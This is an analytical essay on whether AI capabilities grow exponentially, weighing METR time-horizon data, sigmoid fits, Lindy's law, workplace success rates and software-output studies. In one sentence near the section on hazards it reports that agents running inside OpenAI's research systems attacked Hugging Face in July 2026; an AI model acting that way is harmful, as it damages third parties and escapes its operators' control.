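| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising accuracy by half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, doubles the length of the task a model can complete. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases that length tenfold. When mistakes are rare, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

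This answers the claim that small gains in accuracy must mean small gains in usefulness. But exponential growth in task length requires the error rate to keep halving at regular intervals, and the formula doesn't explain why it should. If errors fell at the same rate as the loss does under the 2020 scaling law, a fivefold annual increase in computation would cut them by about 8% a year. Task length would then also grow by about 8% a year, whereas METR's seven-month doubling time implies growth of about 230% a year. Mistakes on METR's tasks must therefore have fallen far faster than the loss.

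The two assumptions are also too simple. Sinha and colleagues tested them by giving each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and added its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of the ordinary models they compared, Qwen3-32B, was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that error rate until turn 69.

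Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. When the experimenters planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later turns became less accurate, even in larger models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were not affected in this way. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

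Ord reached a similar formula from METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. If that chance halves every seven months, the time horizon doubles every seven months at any chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

A constant failure rate also implies that the 50% horizon is $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8$, or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model of late 2025, it was nearly eleven times as long (4 hours 49 minutes against 27 minutes), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

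Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis and now thinks that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that METR's curves cannot establish this either. Suppose an agent has a high, constant failure rate on half of the tasks and a very low, constant one on the rest. Most of its failures come early, so the rate averaged over all the tasks appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Sinha and colleagues' calculation is therefore a good reason not to dismiss small gains in accuracy, but it is not a reliable way to forecast task length.

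### S-curves that come from the scale

The simplest argument for an S-curve is that many benchmarks stop at 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this argument against Ethan Mollick, a Wharton management professor who had drawn exponential curves through four sets of test scores. His curve for GDPval, which compares AI with human experts on professional tasks, doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026. The curve would therefore pass 100% in late April, which is impossible for a score. The essay concludes that the four charts are evidence of logistic improvement.

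The criticism of the exponential curves is right, but the flattening of benchmark scores doesn't show whether capability itself is levelling off. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as a logistic function of capability minus difficulty. If a system starts at 50% on a benchmark with a slope of one and gains one unit of capability every year, its scores run 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, although capability rises by the same amount each year. Detecting a real ceiling in capability requires a measure that has no maximum score.

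### The S-curve in METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026 by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, uses the time horizon because it has no upper limit. The paper fits a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, to the 50% time horizon $h$ as a function of the release date $d$. The data are the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit puts the inflection point far in the future, but the paper's fit puts it in the past, on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error of the logistic curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These must be squared minutes, since the square roots are about 5 and 18, and an error of 18 hours would be larger than any horizon in the data.

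This comparison uses an error measure that favours the S-curve, the apparent clear winner. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models, because only they have horizons long enough to produce large errors. A curve that misses a 150-minute horizon by 20% is off by 30 minutes, which gives a squared error of 900. A curve that predicts five minutes for GPT-3.5, which managed about 30 seconds, is ten times too high, yet its squared error is only about 20. With squared error in logarithms, the second miss counts about 160 times as much as the first.

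METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, so it was minimizing proportional error over all seven years. The sigmoid was fitted to minimize error in minutes, the same measure on which it was then found to fit better than the exponential.

The sigmoid could not have fit worse than an exponential fitted by the same method, because a logistic curve whose inflection lies far in the future is practically an exponential. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters instead of two, so with only 15 data points, some improvement was to be expected. Both errors are in-sample, meaning that they compare each curve with the data used to fit it. A fairer test is to compare the curves' predictions for models that were not used to fit either one.

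Ge and his co-authors didn't rest their case on the single sigmoid. They believe that two technologies have driven progress, the base model and the reasoning that developers added from September 2024 onwards. Their second model multiplies them:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Base ability $b$ and reasoning ability $r$ each follow their own sigmoid, and $r$ counts as zero for models that don't reason. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. So base models had already begun to flatten while reasoning kept the total rising. This version has a squared error of 204, which is larger than the single sigmoid's partly because the team fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks rather than directly to the horizons. When they replaced both sigmoids with exponentials, the error was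 2,875.

They also prove a theorem about multiplying S-curves. Take $k$ technologies whose inflection points lie at equal distances $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ at least 2:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

A sigmoid is almost exponential well before its inflection point, so the product of $k$ sigmoids at first grows like $e^{kx}$. Each technology stops contributing growth once it passes its inflection. With three technologies, the growth rate steps down from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the full ceiling.

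Several S-curves in sequence can therefore look like an exponential over a limited period, though on a logarithmic chart the line becomes less steep at each step. The line stays straight only if a new technology starts contributing whenever an old one reaches its ceiling. Whether that will happen is an empirical question, which the theorem doesn't answer because it assumes a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling.

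The authors call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. They concede that their comparisons are in-sample, that the fitting methods differ, that their model has more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the idea that the two abilities multiply. The title of the version for a leading machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much bolder than those caveats, although the abstract still stresses fragility and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

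### What the later models did

Newer models soon contradicted the single sigmoid. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and METR then estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. A sigmoid that passed near that point, already beyond its midpoint, would level off at no more than twice that horizon, or about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released just after the last of the 15 models, exceeded that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its very wide confidence interval is 5 hours.

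In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but he objects that people keep claiming the slowdown is starting whenever they happen to look. His example is solar power. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* predicted that installations were about to level off, while they kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations has likewise repeatedly forecast an end to falling birth rates in countries where they continued to fall.

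These are well-chosen failures, but a list of failures doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed. Alexander himself describes a trend that did flatten. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because no one had enough reason to pay for the next generation. This matches the pattern Ge and his co-authors describe, in which progress comes as a series of S-curves and levels off when no new curve begins.

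His evidence also doesn't count against their two-component model. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards, so no model released before Alexander wrote could have distinguished the two. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is higher than either projects. But starting from the roughly three hours that Lee gives for GPT-5 and doubling every seven months gives about five and a half hours by February 2026, which is just inside METR's interval. A decisive test needs horizons measured after July 2026, and by then the best models were solving so many of METR's hardest tasks that METR could no longer measure their horizons reliably.

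### How long should a trend last?

Alexander offers a rule for people who trust none of these models. Lindy's law holds that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. In the version of the law that he uses, the chance that a trend of age $a$ survives for another $t$ years is

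$$P = \frac{a}{a + t}$$

The trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, and so a 22% chance of ending within that time. Its chance of lasting another seven years is one half.

The 22% depends on whether Lindy's law describes the median or the average remaining life. Alexander says that a process lasts *on average* as long again, but his formula makes seven years the median remaining life, and the average it implies is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long the signals of alien civilisations might last, states the law in terms of the average. If the average remaining life equals the present age, the trend's chance of surviving two more years is the square of Alexander's figure, $(7/9)^2$ or 60%, and the chance that it ends within that time rises to 40%.

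The estimate also depends on the starting date. Under Alexander's rule, a trend's age is measured from when it last changed shape. If reasoning models changed it in September 2024, the trend was about 20 months old when he wrote, and the original formula gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years. Starting from the revival of neural networks in 2012 gives 12.5%. A trend can also end by speeding up, which would not reassure people who worry about risk.

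The physicist Carlton Caves criticised the same formula in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), when others were using it to predict the lifetimes of everything from publications to people. The formula assumes that the risk of something ending falls steadily as it ages, and that nothing else is known about how long such things last. It gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180. Caves argues that the calculation should include any known time scale from the start, such as the typical human lifespan.

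Alexander would agree, since he recommends the rule only for complete ignorance and prefers a model of the process where one exists. For AI, we know something about the process. If training computation grew fivefold a year for another seven years, it would rise by a factor of about 78,000. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $740 billion. The growth in computation is therefore unlikely to last as long again as it already has, and capability can keep growing for that long only if most of the gains come from better algorithms or from AI systems that do the research.

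## The case that benchmarks overstate change in real work

Other critics accept that test scores may keep rising exponentially for years, but doubt that offices, laboratories and software companies are changing nearly as fast. If they are right, the second premise of the compounding argument, that ever more people and decisions come within AI's reach, could fail even while the first holds.

### Methods, applications and diffusion

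The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They separate three things that people tend to merge when they talk about "AI progress". Methods are advances in what models can do, applications are the products companies build with those models, and diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy.

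Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, further divide diffusion into early adoption and the slower adaptation of work to the new tool. Each stage has its own measure. Benchmarks measure methods, studies of people working with and without a product measure applications, surveys measure adoption, and economic statistics measure adaptation. These measures can give very different impressions at the same time. In figures Narayanan cites, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

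The pace of the later stages depends on how quickly organisations change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say its core is this account of cause and effect, not any particular forecast, and call it "a very weak claim". That makes it hard to refute but also less of an answer to the compounding argument, since someone could accept all the stages and still expect AI to pass through them in three years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the original essay's stronger claims, including that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse and that AI progress has strict speed limits.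 How much is lost between the stages has to be measured.

### What a test leaves out

Some of the benchmark gain is lost before diffusion begins. Benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, as Lee observes, whereas tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. The goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR has now added some tasks of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them.

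Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that a time horizon measured on software tasks need not carry over to other work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people were still writing their own when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) criticizes GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks that hundreds of experts helped to build, as a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate the automation of jobs.

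### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Until recently, nobody could quantify the gap between benchmark gains and change in real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), Ramez Naam tries to quantify it with data from inside two AI companies.

Naam, a technology writer, starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026. For newer models he estimates the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used similar reasoning with Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. In the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario, AI would by now be completing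 tasks several months long.

Naam then uses charts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate workplace horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time in real work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) showed how often its researchers' coding agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths in each month from January to July. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. The benchmark-based horizons in the table are Naam's workplace horizons multiplied by his gaps.

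| Company | 80% horizon at work | Benchmark-based 80% horizon | Gap | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33-fold | 5.0 |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41-fold | 5.4 |

Against the original *AI 2027* scenario, the gap is more than a hundredfold.

Slow adoption can't explain these gaps, because the users are AI researchers who have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. The gaps must come from a difference between what a model can do on a test and what it can do in a particular job.

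The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company's own data give because Naam raised the success rates to allow for cases where researchers gave an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, or where its tools broke down. He reports that the size of the adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions.

A larger uncertainty is how human time is measured. METR's task lengths are times for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates of human time are closer to the expert's pace, this difference accounts for up to a factor of ten in the gaps. Removing the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or roughly two doublings.

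In OpenAI's September data, an AI classifier judged whether a task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If many of those sessions were failures, the true success rates are lower than reported.

### How agents can fail short tasks and finish long ones

A 16-minute horizon at 80% success is compatible with OpenAI's own headline figure, which is for about 50% success. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, found that agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

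METR's success curve from earlier shows how far apart the two can be. Here the curve runs through OpenAI's two success rates, each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
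| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points, so tasks have to be very short before agents reach 80%. Agents have a 63% chance of success on an hour-long task, and the chance reaches 80% only when the task is cut to 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since he adjusted the data and did not have to extrapolate from two points.

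The same curves give two different speeds of progress. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is well within the range of METR's benchmark trends. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third, but this result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the March success rate for the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon in March would have been 9 minutes and would have nearly doubled by October. Naam's monthly data are better evidence, and he too finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

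Task length probably matters so little because success depends so much on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments.

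Suppose that agents complete 95% of one kind of task and 25% of another, whatever the length. If 70% of all tasks are of the easier kind, the overall success rate is 74%. The agents then have no 80% horizon, even for one-minute tasks, although they complete nearly all of the easier tasks. Impossible tasks also lower the measured horizon. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the rest scores only 72%. Correcting for this on the October curve would lengthen the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 32, which would close only one of the five doublings in Naam's gap.

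The right success threshold depends on how serious a failure would be. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, calls 50% a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. A company that lets AI change its payroll system has good reason to want those figures. But an agent that works half the time may be very useful to a researcher who can quickly spot a bad result and try again. OpenAI staff, asked what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Mistakes are not always easy to spot, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions work that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

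### More code, and somewhat more software

Success on single tasks is weak evidence of how much more an organisation produces. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

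The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. About 12% came immediately and the rest built up with use, although productive developers may also use AI more. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

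The extra work seems real, since pull requests got larger and features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. But the company had set no limits on AI spending and was keen on the technology, so the results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. In code repositories created before 2022, adoption raised output by only about 12%, compared with 44% in newer ones.

Inputs grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Inputs also rose at OpenAI, where the running time of agents per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

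Human code review did not keep pace with the growth in code. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Together these figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, with their coverage rising from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues could not measure outages, hidden defects or the value of the added code. The ninefold increase in pull requests without human review may matter more for risk than the 1.46-fold gain in output.

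Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains into later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Their estimates combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

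| Measure of output | Factor of increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A seventeenfold increase in code corresponds to only a 30% increase in released software. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

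Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. At each stage of production, output from the stage before combines with human effort, and the two substitute for each other poorly. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all. A simplified stage with equal weights looks like this:

$$y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

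Here $x$ is the code arriving from the previous stage, $h$ is human effort such as reviewing, and $y$ is the stage's output. All three start at 1. If $h$ stays the same, doubling $x$ with AI raises $y$ by 21%, and even unlimited code from AI raises it by only 26%. Exponential growth at one stage can therefore leave the final product almost unchanged.

The bottleneck could ease, because the equation implies that $y$ would double if AI also doubled the amount each person could review. The company that He and colleagues studied has already moved much of its reviewing to AI, so today's ratio of code to releases may be a poor guide to next year's.

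### A lag or a limit?

A gap between tests and work doesn't by itself slow the growth in either. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. If the workplace horizon were 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, it would reach the current benchmark level in 20 months if it doubled every four months, or in just under three years if it doubled every seven. The workplace would then follow the benchmarks with a delay.

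In *The most important graph in AI*, Todd cites evidence for a delay of this kind. METR rated its tasks by how "messy" they were, and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. But none of those tasks was as messy as original research. Naam's strongest evidence on the other side is that the gap has been widening. If the delay were fixed and both horizons doubled at the same pace, the ratio between them would stay constant. However, his comparison of growth rates covers five months at one company, which is too short a period to settle the matter.

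Changes in the tasks people give to AI make even that comparison uncertain. OpenAI warns that part of its reported improvement may reflect what researchers chose to delegate. They may have learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of those, which would exaggerate progress. But they may also have delegated harder tasks, which would hide progress, and OpenAI's September report did find them delegating higher-level work. Suppose agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and nine tasks in ten are easy. The overall success rate is 74%. If the agents improve to 90% and 40%, but half the tasks are now hard, the overall rate falls to 65%.

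The case from workplace data is weakest for hazards that need neither reliability nor wide use. An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need an 80% success rate. At 35% per attempt, five independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, since an agent that fails a task once often fails it every time, but repetition still favours the attacker. These hazards can also arise before the economy reorganises. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI's own research systems. Three months later, by Naam's estimate, OpenAI's agents were still failing one in five tasks that would take a person 15 minutes.

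## Which curve fits the capability data

The argument that AI risk is compounding starts from the premise that AI capability grows exponentially. The two broadest measures of capability, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index, now cover enough models to rule out some growth curves.

### METR's series and its revisions

The table gives 50% time horizons for leading models since GPT-4. It has three columns of estimates because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March.

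| Model | Release | Original tasks | Larger set, January 2026 | After the correction of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | about 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
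| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | about 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | – | about 40 h, on new tasks |

The first two columns of estimates come from METR, and the third mostly from Lee's account of METR's chart in April. The last and roughest figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

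In January METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. Its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The horizon grew 54-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 on the original tasks and 91-fold between the same models on the larger set.

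In March, METR corrected a mistake involving regularization, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit away from extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

METR's estimated doubling time has become much shorter since 2025, when Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for models going back to 2019. In January 2026, METR found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. According to Faisal, the November 2026 update gives roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days.

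A single change of pace would produce much the same pattern as growth that keeps speeding up. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months afterwards, a line fitted to all the data would give a doubling time somewhere in between, and a later starting date would give a shorter one. If growth were still accelerating, the newest estimate of the doubling time should be below 89 days. It is above that, but this is only weak evidence against further acceleration because the tasks changed in the meantime.

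The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time more than the correction does. On the original tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. Cutting the last horizon by 20% would lengthen an 89-day doubling time only to about 92 days, because it removes about a third of a doubling from the just under eight between January 2024 and November 2025.

### Too few long tasks

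GPT-5's time horizon has had three official estimates: 2 hours 17 minutes, 3 hours 34 minutes and about 3 hours. The difference between the first two equals more than two months of progress at the current pace. Estimates for newer models are even less certain.

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

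Chance can hide a doubling of the time horizon in results from 31 long tasks. Suppose each task took people exactly eight hours and success followed METR's curve, which has a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would complete about 18 tasks on average, and one with a 24-hour horizon about 22. Luck can easily shift either count by four or five tasks. At the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6, roughly 5 and 66 hours, the expected counts are 13 and 27.

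The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. If those estimates were twice the true lengths, the best models' horizons would also be overstated by a factor of about two. For these reasons, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

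### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR responded with a harder set of tasks. Some should take people far longer than anything in the original set, and more of them are open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results, with a focus on skills that matter for AI research.

The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, which is evidence against the idea that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was a brief spurt. There is no sign yet of the slowdown that *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted would begin in 2026.

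The trend is much less clear for work that gives no quick feedback. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. Tests can check a program within minutes, but a researcher who chooses a new direction may wait months to learn whether it was good, and even then colleagues may disagree. METR tried two tasks of this kind. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

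METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. However, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and according to Faisal's article, no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, the models fall well short of a good human researcher.

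Performance has improved here, but verbal grades don't give a doubling time. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be a small improvement near the threshold or a very large one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR found earlier that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The evidence for an exponential therefore mainly covers work that a computer can check.

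### Forecasts from before 2026

A curve that fits past data well may still predict poorly. Models released after November 2025 allow a rough test of the curves that METR and others had fitted to earlier models. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, and extends each curve 283 days to early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

| Curve | Predicted 50% horizon |
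|---|---|
| Same number of minutes added each month since GPT-4 | 6 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 14 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 22 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 45 hours |

The reported figure for Astra is about 40 hours. Linear growth in hours gives less than a sixth of that, and the old seven-month trend gives about a third. The 89-day trend comes close. The two-part S-curve from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* follows METR's old exponential until July 2026 and then flattens, so its value for September should be below 14 hours.

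One rounded figure on a new set of tasks can't settle the choice between neighbouring rows. If the true value were 25 hours, the 131-day trend would fit best. But the seven-month trend would fit only if the figure were off by about a factor of three in the right direction, and the linear trend only if it were off by far more.

Cotra's public forecast in January 2026 allowed for some of this uncertainty. The long-run trend implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might be faster than that trend, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought she had been much too conservative, and Astra reached roughly 40 hours with almost four months of the year left.

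### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful comparison of curves so far. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to classify data.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. A straight line on the logarithm of the horizon means ordinary exponential growth in hours.

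| Curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon | Meaning for the horizon in hours |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Fixed doubling time |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Different doubling times, with a possible jump between them |
| Straight line with at most one break | Doubling time that may change once |
| Line with a logarithmic extra, $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Growth rate that rises more and more slowly |
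| Quadratic, $a + bt + ct^2$ | Growth rate that rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law, $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ with $p > 1$ | Growth rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential, $a + be^{ct}$ | Growth rate that itself has an exponential part |
| Hyperbolic, $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite horizon at a fixed date |

The test imitates forecasting. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the data up to January 2024 and compared its predictions with the results for later models. It then repeated the process, adding one data point at a time. The main score was the average error over the following six months, with larger errors counting disproportionately. Fitting the old data more closely therefore doesn't improve a flexible curve's score if it makes the predictions worse.

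Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four ways of choosing the data, such as only record-setting models or only the big companies' numbered releases. One of the four fills in the days between releases, because companies that release models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve fit best.

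Three of the four measures show that progress has sped up since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models were the best predictor across the measures. The reasoning models' line started with a one-off jump and was about two to three times as steep. On the logarithm of the time horizon, that slope means a doubling time a half to a third as long, which fits the fall from seven months to roughly three or four.

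This favours a single speed-up in 2024 over continuous acceleration, but only by a small margin. On each individual measure, several continuously accelerating curves did about as well, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The label "reasoning" is also loose. Companies began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models think for longer in the same few months, so the data don't show which change mattered most.

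WeirdML is the exception, since a single straight line with no acceleration predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which could explain the lack of acceleration. Another possible explanation is that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend.

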